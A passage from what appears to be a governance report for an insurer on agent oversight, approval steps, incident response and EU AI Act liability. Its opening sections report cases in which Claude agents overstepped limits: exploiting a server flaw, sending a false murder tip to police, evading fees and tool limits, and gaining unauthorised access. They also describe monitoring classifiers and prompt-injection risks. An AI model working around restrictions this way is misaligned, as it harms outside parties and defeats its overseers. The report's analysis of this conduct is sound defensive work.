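AI developers also run agents unattended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups what the company's own agents did into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

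The form was on a police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the details:

- **What came in:** an automated test told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for tips.
- **What Claude could reach:** any form on the live web that needed no login.
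- **What went out:** a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description. The page contained no description. Claude left the name and contact fields empty.
- **What changed afterwards:** Anthropic shut down the automated process and added a validation step for future tests.

The test's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general. Whoever wrote them had anticipated the usual ways to cause damage on a website, but not a false witness statement. A rule that let Claude submit forms only on named practice sites would have covered this case without anyone having to anticipate it.

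Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its account to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction that blocks a task instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping with a researcher's statistics project when it used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. The police tip is different because nothing was blocking Claude. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. It says its view of these cases may change with further analysis.

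The point about persistence also applies to companies' own agents. If C's instructions count only a completed booking as success, they encourage any action that fills in the date field. The instructions also have to accept asking a person as a valid outcome, and someone has to be available to answer.

#### How long detection took

Claude sent the fake murder tip on 18 July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, during an internal review, and alerted the police nine days after that, on 7 October. In its own note, Anthropic gives the date of the report as 8 October and says it told the department as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

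Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police, who received the tip, didn't know about it either until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also kept the police from seeing the tip, the one event that might have led to a complaint.

Searching old logs is slow, even for a company with Anthropic's resources. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. It missed a batch that also had internet access, so the fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR,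 an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found no further cases as severe.

In all four, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A false statement like this can make things worse, because an agent that treats its targets as imaginary has less reason to hold back.

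#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has moved some public tests offline and stopped others, and it is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains Claude, but acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough.

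When Anthropic tested new blocking software on the cases in the October account, it stopped all of them. The result is encouraging but limited, because the developers already knew those cases. Another safeguard, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, uses a classifier during a run to detect when a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. It then blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For C, blocking an action before it runs would prevent a bad booking that might otherwise be found in a log ten weeks later.

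Anthropic says the October cases had "minimal real-world impact", but it is judging its own product. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight group, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it "underscores the need" for independent verification. The cases come from tests and internal work, some of it on random web pages, so the insurer can't use them to estimate an error rate for an agent that talks to 300 known garages. They happened, though, at a company that specialises in this problem and employs people to look for it.

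### Approval steps and their limits

An approval step would have stopped the police tip if the reviewer had read it. Whether reviewers read requests depends heavily on how many they get. Reviewing 500 requests a day at 30 seconds each takes more than four hours. If 99% of them are fine, only five a day have something wrong, and most people will start approving by habit.

The better evidence on this comes from medicine, where software has interrupted professionals with warnings for decades. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of studies of hospital prescribing systems, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many overrides were justified because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 50 alerts may dismiss the 51st out of habit, without reading it.

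People can also review badly when they have plenty of time. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Neither study is about approving an agent's actions, and a wrong garage is easier to spot than a tumour. Still, it would be optimistic to expect a claims handler with 500 requests in the queue to do better than these radiologists.

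#### Approving everything or only what is costly to undo

Existing products differ in when they ask for the user's approval. Staufer and colleagues found that command-line coding agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command, while several browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as signing in or paying.

This invented example compares reviewing every request with reviewing only those that are costly to undo. It covers a month of 20 working days, with 500 requests a day, 25 of them costly to undo. One request in a hundred is wrong, among costly requests and others alike. An error in a costly request loses the insurer £4,000, and any other error loses it £20. A reviewer who sees every request spends 30 seconds on each and, approving by habit, catches only 30% of the errors. A reviewer who sees only the 25 costly requests spends five minutes on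 each and catches 80% of the errors in them.

| | Approve every action | Approve only the costly ones |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 83 hours | 42 hours |
| Costly errors missed | 3.5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Other errors missed | 66.5 of 95 | All 95 |
| Loss from missed errors | £15,330 | £5,900 |

Selective approval takes half as much time as reviewing everything and leads to far smaller losses, even though it lets through every small error. This result depends on the catch rates. If the person reviewing everything could catch 80% of errors all month, the loss would fall to £4,380. The insurer would then save £1,520 compared with selective approval, but the review would take an extra 42 hours. That is a saving of about £36 per extra hour, roughly what the reviewer costs.

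Selective approval needs a reliable way to identify high-risk actions. If the model decides which of its own actions are sensitive, a misreading can both cause an error and hide it from the reviewer. Ordinary code should decide instead, based on the type of action, the amount and the recipient. Any action not on a list of low-risk actions should go to a person, the reverse of the rule that let the police tip through. The code should also count actions, because 300 small changes to customers' addresses in one night carry a high risk together even if each is trivial.

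If the approval screen shows only the model's summary ("confirm booking with usual garage"), the handler is approving a description that may be wrong in the same way as the action. The screen should show the exact recipient, the old and new values of each field, and the message that led to the change. A handler could then see that the garage wrote "Thursday" on a Tuesday and ask which Thursday it meant.

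The insurer can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding a few wrong requests to the queue each week, which the system blocks even if someone approves them. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the approval step stops roughly 60% of errors of that type. Staff should know about the tests, or they will feel tricked.

### Logging, stopping and undoing

When nobody approves an agent's actions, the insurer relies on noticing errors afterwards and reversing them. Its options for doing so differ a great deal between the three deployments.

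| | A, writing and meetings | B, claims replies | C, repair bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can log | Prompts and answers, as far as the vendor keeps them | Searches, drafts and edits that the platform records | Every input, tool call and result, if the engineers save them |
| How it can stop it | Turn off the feature or remove licences | Turn off the agent in the platform's settings | Disable its identity, its triggers or its network access |
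| What it can undo | Nothing in other systems; staff must find text they pasted elsewhere | Changes to records, if the platform keeps old versions; not letters already sent | The date in the claim; the garage has to cancel its side |
| Who holds the switch | The insurer's administrator, and the vendor for the service itself | The platform administrator, and the vendor for anything without a setting | The engineer on call |

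The answers in B's column depend on the product, and public documents often don't provide them. Of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues examined, 10 provide a detailed trace of an agent's actions and reasoning, and six summarise the reasoning without detailing the tool calls. Twelve have no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. For many enterprise agents, the researchers could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs.

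Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop an agent. Four have none, although their agents act autonomously, and three of these, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, are platforms that companies build on. These products may still have a stop button, but an administrator who needs it urgently could struggle to find it without documentation. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. If B shared such a platform with an agent that sends out emergency payments after floods, the insurer would hesitate to stop them all, and B would keep running while people argued about what to do.

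Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. If an engineer halts C after a garage has accepted a booking but before C has entered the date, the garage expects a car that nobody will bring. C should therefore save its position after each step, so that someone can list the unfinished tasks. Stopping the program also doesn't cancel its tokens, and emails keep arriving while it is off. If 200 emails are waiting when it restarts, they may trigger 200 runs at once, some for repairs that handlers have since arranged by phone.

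Logs help only if someone checks them. Suppose an employee checks 20 random bookings a day and 1% of all bookings are wrong. The sample would contain no error on 82% of days (0.99^20), so the insurer would need five or six days on average to find the first one. A rarer fault would take far longer to find. Automatic alerts can catch some of the errors that the sample misses by flagging a claim whose date changes twice, a garage with twice its usual bookings, or a customer who replies to a confirmation text.

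If C made 300 bookings every day and a fault went unnoticed for 72 days, as long as the police tip did, 21,600 bookings could need checking. Someone would complain about most wrong dates within a week. Faults last when nobody complains about them, for example if C sends each garage slightly more personal data than the garage needs.

### The order of actions after an incident

When something has gone wrong with C, the insurer should work in this order:

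1. **Stop new actions.** The engineer on call pauses the triggers, disables C's identity and revokes its tokens. Nobody deletes C, because its configuration is evidence.
2. **Save the evidence.** This includes the logs, the instructions, the versions of the model and tools, and the messages that started the affected runs.
3. **List what C changed and sent.** The list should start from the last run that someone has confirmed was correct, which may be well before the first complaint.
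4. **Contact people who could still act on the error.** Garages with a booking tomorrow come before those with one next week.
5. **Restore the records.** Staff correct the affected fields one by one instead of restoring whole claims.
6. **Find the cause.** Engineers replay the same messages on a test copy until the fault appears, then check that the repair removes it.
7. **Restart slowly.** A person sorts the waiting emails, and C starts with a few garages and a temporary approval step.

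The engineer stops C before saving evidence because C makes about 30 bookings an hour over a ten-hour day, and each one adds to the list in step 3. The exception is data that stopping C would erase, such as data held only in the memory of a running virtual machine. The engineer should copy that data first if it takes a minute or two.

Steps 3 and 4 will overlap. Anthropic finished its technical review before it told the Philadelphia police, which delayed the notice by nine days. The tip was already in a spam folder, so the delay probably changed little. But a garage that is about to order parts needs a call within the hour, even if the caller can't yet explain what happened. The insurer's lawyers should also be told on the first day, since reporting deadlines may have started.

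For B, the insurer can carry out the first step only through the platform's settings and may need the vendor's help with the second. It should immediately open an urgent case with the vendor and export whatever logs it can, because the vendor may delete them on schedule. For A, there is no agent to stop, and the insurer mostly has to find out who relied on the wrong text.

The insurer should rehearse the first step, ideally on a Sunday, using a test claim and whoever is on call. If that person takes 40 minutes to find the right password, C would have made another 20 bookings in a real incident.

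## Who is legally answerable

If Deployment C books a repair with the wrong garage, the customer will normally turn to the insurer, because an AI system is not a legal person and can't be sued. Whether the insurer can pass on any of the cost, and what it owes regulators, depends on who built the system, what the system is for and the terms of the contracts.

If the insurer is British and also sells policies in Ireland, the EU's AI Act applies to its Irish business. The Act covers companies outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output. UK data protection law uses the same basic roles as EU data protection law.

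### Provider and deployer

The AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

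The insurer is a deployer of A and B, and the vendors are the providers. The insurer is both provider and deployer of C. It counts as the provider even if it doesn't sell C, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The company that rents out the underlying model has separate duties as a model provider.

The Act does not mention agents, but the European Commission's preliminary view, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, is that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them. *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked for clarification, warning that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions. C seems to fit the definition, which covers systems that infer from their input how to produce decisions that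 can influence "physical or virtual environments".

### Which uses are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's risk and setting their premiums for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude motor and home insurance. They also exclude claims management, even for health policies, because its purpose is to check whether a claim is valid or how much to pay. On this reading, none of the insurer's three deployments is high-risk.

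The guidelines are a draft from May 2026 and will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The exclusion of claims work could be open to challenge, because the draft defines risk assessment to include deciding whether to "deliver" insurance services and states that claims decisions may affect how a customer benefits from a policy. An agent that rejected health claims would be closer to meeting that definition than B, which drafts letters, or C, which books garages.

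A motor insurer could still have a high-risk agent without realising it. The draft treats accident and sickness cover as health insurance, so an agent that priced a personal accident policy sold alongside car insurance would be high-risk. It would remain high-risk if it also looked for fraud, although a separate fraud detection system would not be. PensionsEurope (2026), an industry body, objects that the draft extends the high-risk category to personal pensions, which the Act's wording does not mention.

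The insurer is perhaps more likely to use AI in a high-risk way with its own staff. Annex III also covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance. A manager's use of A to rate claims handlers from their meeting transcripts would therefore be high-risk. If B warned a handler that a letter was going to the wrong customer, that use would not be high-risk, provided only the handler saw the warning.

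### Duties and dates

Providers and deployers of a high-risk system have these main duties. The deployer duties come from the European Commission's *Article 26*, and the provider duties come from the list in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

| | Deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Tell affected workers and their representatives | Complete a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration, add the CE mark and register the system |
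| During use | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and check any input data it controls | Keep the documentation |
| Logs | Keep those it controls for at least six months | Keep those it controls |
| When something goes wrong | Suspend use if the system presents a serious risk, and tell the provider and the authority | Correct the fault and inform those affected |
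| People subject to decisions | Tell them that the system makes or assists in the decision | Give deployers the information they need |

A deployer that prices life or health insurance must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. It describes who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs, then sends the results to the authority. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method for EU-funded researchers that an insurer could borrow from. The method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, and it does not average the ratings, so mild effects on several rights can't mask a severe effect on one.

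The AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the current dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Banned practices and the duty on AI literacy |
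| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Transparency duties for certain generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III, including life and health insurance and staff monitoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The literacy duty already covers all three of the insurer's deployments, but the July amendment weakened it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

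The transparency duties matter most for C. Since August, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people has had to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the July amendment did not generally postpone these duties. People at the garages read C's messages, so the messages should say that an AI system is making the booking. The insurer is C's provider, so it has to arrange this itself.

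### How a deployer becomes a provider

A company that buys a system can still end up with a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended, gives three ways this can happen:

1. **Putting its name on a high-risk system.** The insurer buys a tool that prices health policies and relabels it as its own. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
2. **Substantially modifying a high-risk system.** The insurer connects that tool to new customer data that the vendor's assessment did not foresee, and the change affects whether the tool meets the Act's requirements.
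3. **Changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.** The insurer sets up an ordinary assistant to rate its claims handlers.

The third can happen through a settings page, without programming. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants.

When the role of provider passes to the customer, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a vendor's terms could therefore leave the insurer with a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

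Who sets the purpose of a general assistant is disputed. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues that the user of a tool such as Copilot or ChatGPT decides its purpose and may therefore take on provider duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place more responsibility on vendors. If a vendor presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant counts as high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's marketing promotes those uses. The insurer could then argue that it had not changed the assistant's purpose and was still only a deployer.

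It is also unclear how much change is "substantial", and agents change often. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the Commission was still preparing guidance on this. Until the guidance arrives, the insurer's safest course is to record why it considers each change minor.

A company that builds on a rented model does not usually become its provider. Fine-tuning can change that, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines set a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. An insurer that fine-tuned a large model on its old claims would use far less. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that even above the threshold, a company's duties as a provider would cover only the modification.

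A company that builds a high-risk system needs written agreements with the suppliers of its models and tools, setting out what information and help they will provide. Free open-source tools are exempt. If an insurer's high-risk agent relied on a free open-source MCP server from a public catalogue, the server's developer would have no duty under the Act to help the insurer comply.

### Who decides how to use personal data

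Data protection law applies whatever the risk class. The company that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on the controller's instructions is a processor. The insurer is the controller of its claims data in all three deployments, even when an agent chooses which file to open.

The vendors of A and B are normally processors. They need a contract with the insurer and must get its authorisation before they bring in subcontractors, such as a second model supplier. A processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. Microsoft, for example, is a processor for Copilot but the controller for its web searches.

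With C, each outside tool can add another recipient. The cloud company that supplies the model is probably a processor. A garage is probably a controller of its own booking records, since it decides how to run its business and has its own legal reasons to keep them. If a network of garages runs the MCP server between them, the network's role is harder to determine. It may be working for the insurer, for the garages or for itself, for example if it analyses bookings to sell market data. Its legal role depends on what it actually does, even if the contract calls it a processor.

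The insurer needs to know every recipient of its customers' data because customers can ask who they are. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who request their data are generally entitled to the names of the actual recipients, not just categories such as "repair firms". If C could choose its own tools, the insurer could answer only if C's log recorded the company behind each tool it used.

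An approved recipient may still receive too much information. If C copied details of a customer's back injury into a booking form, the insurer would have disclosed health data, which has extra legal protection. If the disclosure put the customer at risk, UK law would require the insurer to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The insurer would have this duty even if the model had chosen the words.

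### What a company owes for its chatbot's words

The best-known early ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said customers could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

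The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees.

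The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. Its reasoning applies ordinary law, though, so it would probably persuade judges elsewhere. Courts have since dealt with related questions:

- **Kiel, Germany, February 2024.** A regional court held a business-information website liable after its software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The operator could not avoid liability by pointing out that the process was automatic.
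- **California, July 2024.** In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let a job applicant pursue a claim that a software vendor was itself liable for discrimination, as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. This was a decision to let the case continue, not a finding of discrimination.
- **Hamburg, Germany, September 2025.** A regional court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about how a campaign group was funded. The court treated the statement as the company's own.

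The two German cases concerned damage to reputation, so they only indirectly support a claim by a customer who relied on a false promise. In *Mobley*, the vendor's possible liability did not release the employers.

A colleague wrongly told the flood customer by letter that the excess was waived, which puts the customer in much the same position as Moffatt. To claim for negligent misrepresentation, the customer would have to show that the insurer owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false statement, and that the customer suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. The claim looks strong if the customer ordered more expensive repairs because of the letter. It is weaker if the customer did nothing differently, though the customer could still argue that the letter was a binding promise or complain to a regulator. It makes little difference that Deployment A wrote the faulty summary, because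 an employee sent the letter on the insurer's behalf.

### What a company owes for its agent's acts

There is less law on agents that make bookings or agreements. A useful precedent is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which two companies' trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held it liable. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program to decide whether the other side had known of the mistake.

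Those programs always gave the same output for the same input, but a language model may not, and C's engineers can't foresee every date it will accept. A judge might look instead at what the insurer knew about C's error rate, or at what a garage could reasonably believe C had authority to agree. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* notes that liability rules usually assume clearly defined roles, and that agents can blur these roles. None of these cases decides who bears the loss if a garage's planted text leads C to accept a bad booking. A court would probably not let the insurer pass that loss to an innocent customer.

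The insurer can reduce the uncertainty through its contracts with garages, for example by agreeing that a booking binds the insurer only up to a certain price and that either side can correct an obvious error within a day.

New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss, so they will not help much with C's usual mistakes. The Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over AI faults, but withdrew it in 2025. Most claims about a wrong date or a broken promise therefore still depend on national contract and negligence law.

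### What vendors promise to pay

Vendors often advertise an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims that other people bring against the customer. For generative AI, indemnities mainly cover intellectual property claims, such as an allegation that the output copied somebody's text. They would not normally cover the cost of a missed repair or of a promise made to a flood customer.

Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend commercial Copilot customers against copyright claims over its output if they use the product's built-in safeguards. Customers who build their own applications on models hosted by Microsoft must also take prescribed precautions to get this protection. OpenAI's business terms in 2025 offered a similar defence, but excluded claims arising from the customer's own modifications or from combining the service with other companies' products. They also generally capped liability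 at the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Vendors revise such terms often, so customers need to check the version they signed.

These exclusions matter little for A, which the insurer uses as supplied. C combines a rented model with the insurer's own instructions, a gateway and outside tools, so the model's vendor can more easily argue that the fault came from something it didn't supply. The insurer also has no vendor that takes responsibility for the finished agent.

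| | A, writing and meetings | B, claims replies | C, repair bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role under the AI Act | Deployer | Deployer, unless it changes the purpose to a high-risk one | Provider and deployer |
| High-risk under the draft guidelines | No | No | No |
| Recipients of personal data | The vendor and its subcontractors | The vendor and its subcontractors | The cloud company, garages and any tool operators |
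| Who answers to the customer | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer |
| What it might recover | Losses the vendor's contract covers, up to the cap | The same, unless the insurer's settings caused the loss | Little from the model supplier; possibly something from a garage or tool operator at fault |

A cap on the supplier's liability can matter more than an exclusion. Suppose the insurer pays £60,000 a year for the model behind C, and a faulty update causes £250,000 in rearranged repairs and compensation. Even if the supplier admits fault and no exclusion applies, a cap of 12 months' fees leaves the insurer to pay £190,000. The insurer may benefit more from a higher cap than from a broader copyright indemnity, because C writes short messages to garages and is unlikely to infringe copyright.

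## Matching governance to each kind

The insurer can't govern a deployment it doesn't know about. Its register lists A, B and C, but a company with 2,000 staff almost certainly has other deployments, because vendors add AI features to software it already uses and employees can build agents without asking anyone.

### Finding what is in use

No single list covers everything, so the insurer has to search several places.

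| Where to look | What turns up there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors' admin consoles | AI features in bought software, agents built on a platform, connectors | Products that a team bought by itself |
| Sign-in system | Outside products with access to company accounts, service accounts, agent identities | Agents that use an employee's password |
| Code repositories and cloud accounts | Custom agents and the models they call | Code that exists only on a laptop |
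| Staff computers and network records | Desktop agents, browser extensions, local MCP servers | Private phones and home computers |
| Invoices and expense claims | Paid subscriptions | Free accounts |
| Staff themselves | What people use, and why | What they prefer not to admit |

Administrators should record every feature switched on in the consoles, whether or not anyone uses it. Engineers can search the repositories for model providers' software packages and MCP configuration files. A staff survey works better if it asks about tasks ("do you use anything to summarise letters?") rather than about AI, since many employees won't think of a button in their email program as AI. They will also answer more honestly if the insurer promises not to punish anyone for what they report.

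The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose the technical searches find 30 deployments and the staff survey finds 24, with 18 on both lists, so the insurer knows of 36. Ecologists estimate animal populations from overlapping samples, and their formula gives 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40, so about four deployments are probably still missing. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a deployment more likely to be on the other. But a popular tool will turn up on both, and an agent that one analyst runs at night may be on neither, so 40 is probably too low.

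The register should also cover pilots and agents in development, as the consultancy Bain recommends, and record each agent's owner, permissions, degree of autonomy, stage and permitted models. The insurer should add whose credentials the agent uses, its connectors and triggers, how to stop it, and the date of its last review.

Few companies seem to have this groundwork in place. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, cites an AWS-commissioned survey of European businesses. More than half used AI, but only 24% had a documented approach to using it responsibly and 10% had a data governance strategy.

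### Classifying by greatest reach

A deployment's kind depends on the greatest reach its current settings allow, even if staff rarely use it. An assistant that mostly summarises documents but can also send email is an externally connected agent, because an attacker only needs the email function to work once.

Control of a browser has the same effect. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, points out that an agent with a computer and browser can take any action a person could take with them. The agent doesn't need a connector for each system. If nobody knows what a deployment can reach, the insurer should treat it as externally connected until somebody finds out.

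Companies need to classify linked deployments together. Suppose B writes a note in a claim and C copies part of that note into a message to a garage. Text from a claimant's letter can then influence what C sends outside the company, even though B has no outside tools and C never reads letters.

Reach determines the kind, but the register should also record autonomy, because autonomy can change while reach stays the same. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. Markovic reports that the Brazilian bank Bradesco also asks whether a system runs live or in batches. The question is useful because someone can check a batch before it takes effect.

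### Requirements for each kind

The requirements below are cumulative, so a platform-integrated agent must also meet those in the assistant column, except any that would turn off access it needs for its job.

| | Vendor assistant | Platform-integrated agent | Externally connected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Manager of the software contract | Head of the team that uses it, with a platform administrator | The same head, with a named engineer and a stand-in |
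| Who approves it | IT and the data protection lead | The owner of the data, and security | A senior manager outside the project, with security and legal |
| Evidence before launch | Vendor's data terms; a small quality test | Sample of file permissions; test from an ordinary account; attack results for the whole product | The insurer's own attack test; tested stop and restore; results of a supervised run |
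| Minimum controls | Company accounts only; data connections off; every setting chosen explicitly | User's own rights, limited to the task; no web images; a person sends anything that leaves | Own identity; fixed tools and destinations; gateway; approval of costly actions |
| Monitoring | Weekly check of settings and vendor notices; quarterly quality test | Monthly sample of searches and drafts; regular access reviews | Daily sample of actions; automatic alerts; someone on call |
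| Events that force a new review | Access to company data; any connector or action; a changed model or supplier | Write access; a new connector; an event trigger; a changed model | A new tool or destination; wider write access; an event trigger; a changed model; fewer approvals |

The assistant column is short because a vendor assistant can't act, so a wrong answer does no harm until a person uses it. The column includes the data terms and the weekly settings check because the vendor holds the text and can change the defaults.

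A platform-integrated agent with access to company data inherits old permission errors. The owner of the data has to approve the agent because security staff can't tell whether 400 people need the flood archive. The agent uses the current user's rights because a shared account would let every clerk open everything that account can. The task limit reduces what an instruction hidden in a letter could expose. Blocking web images closes the route that EchoLeak used. A person sends each reply because it may go to whoever planted the instruction.

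An externally connected agent exchanges text and data with other organisations, often when no employee is present. It needs its own identity because there may be no current user whose access rights it could use. Fixed tools protect against updates that suppliers make without notice, and a gateway can block a bad message whatever led the model to write it. Actions with serious consequences need approval because some can't be undone. The daily sample and alerts are needed because errors that nobody complains about can last for months. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to find the false police tip.

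The events in the last row can each undermine an earlier approval:

- **Write access** lets an error enter the records, where the agent may later retrieve it as fact.
- **A new connector** can add the outbound channel that an attacker needs, even if it only reads.
- **An event trigger** lets outsiders decide when and how often the agent runs.
- **A changed model** makes the old test results unreliable, since resistance to planted instructions varies widely between models.

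A new review only needs to cover what the event affects. If the vendor replaces B's model, the insurer can rerun its saved tests in a day without reviewing the file permissions again.

A custom agent goes in the column that matches its reach, but it always needs a named engineer because no vendor will repair it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells departments to pause, reassign or deactivate an agent when its owner leaves, unless someone else has explicitly taken over. The insurer should apply this rule to every agent, including those that employees built for their own use.

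### The joint guidance of May 2026

Six cyber security agencies from five countries published their joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. Besides the Australian Signals Directorate, they were CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
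- **Design and configuration:** a company sets the agent up badly, for instance by checking permissions only at start-up.
- **Behaviour:** the agent misreads a goal, takes a harmful shortcut or follows an attacker's instructions.
- **Structural:** a fault spreads through connected agents, tools and outside components.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which decision caused an outcome, or who answers for it.

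The agencies advise companies to expand an agent's access and independence in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them further and when to reduce them. They also suggest considering simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping a low-value process. For example, a garage network with an ordinary online booking form might not need an agent.

Their strictest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out B, whose claims files include medical reports. C comes closer to meeting it, since it needs only vehicle and contact details.

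The agencies don't state this limit consistently. The Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) web summary advises limiting agents to low-risk tasks but leaves out "non-sensitive". The main recommendations in CISA's (2026) announcement include neither restriction, although they warn against broad access, especially to sensitive data. The guidance itself also describes a procedure for approving high-stakes actions, in which several agents agree and then a person approves, but companies that kept to low-risk tasks would have little use for it.

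The most workable reading of the guidance is in its conclusion, where the agencies advise starting with low-risk tasks and assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The insurer can treat the restriction as the default and record its reasons for any exception.

### The case for wider use under strict controls

IMDA is more permissive. It published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA says organisations can adopt agents with greater confidence if they manage the risks properly. One of the framework's levels of human involvement requires approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, so an agent could make smaller payments on its own. IMDA also accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It recommends monitoring how often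 reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond, which can reveal whether they are approving out of habit.

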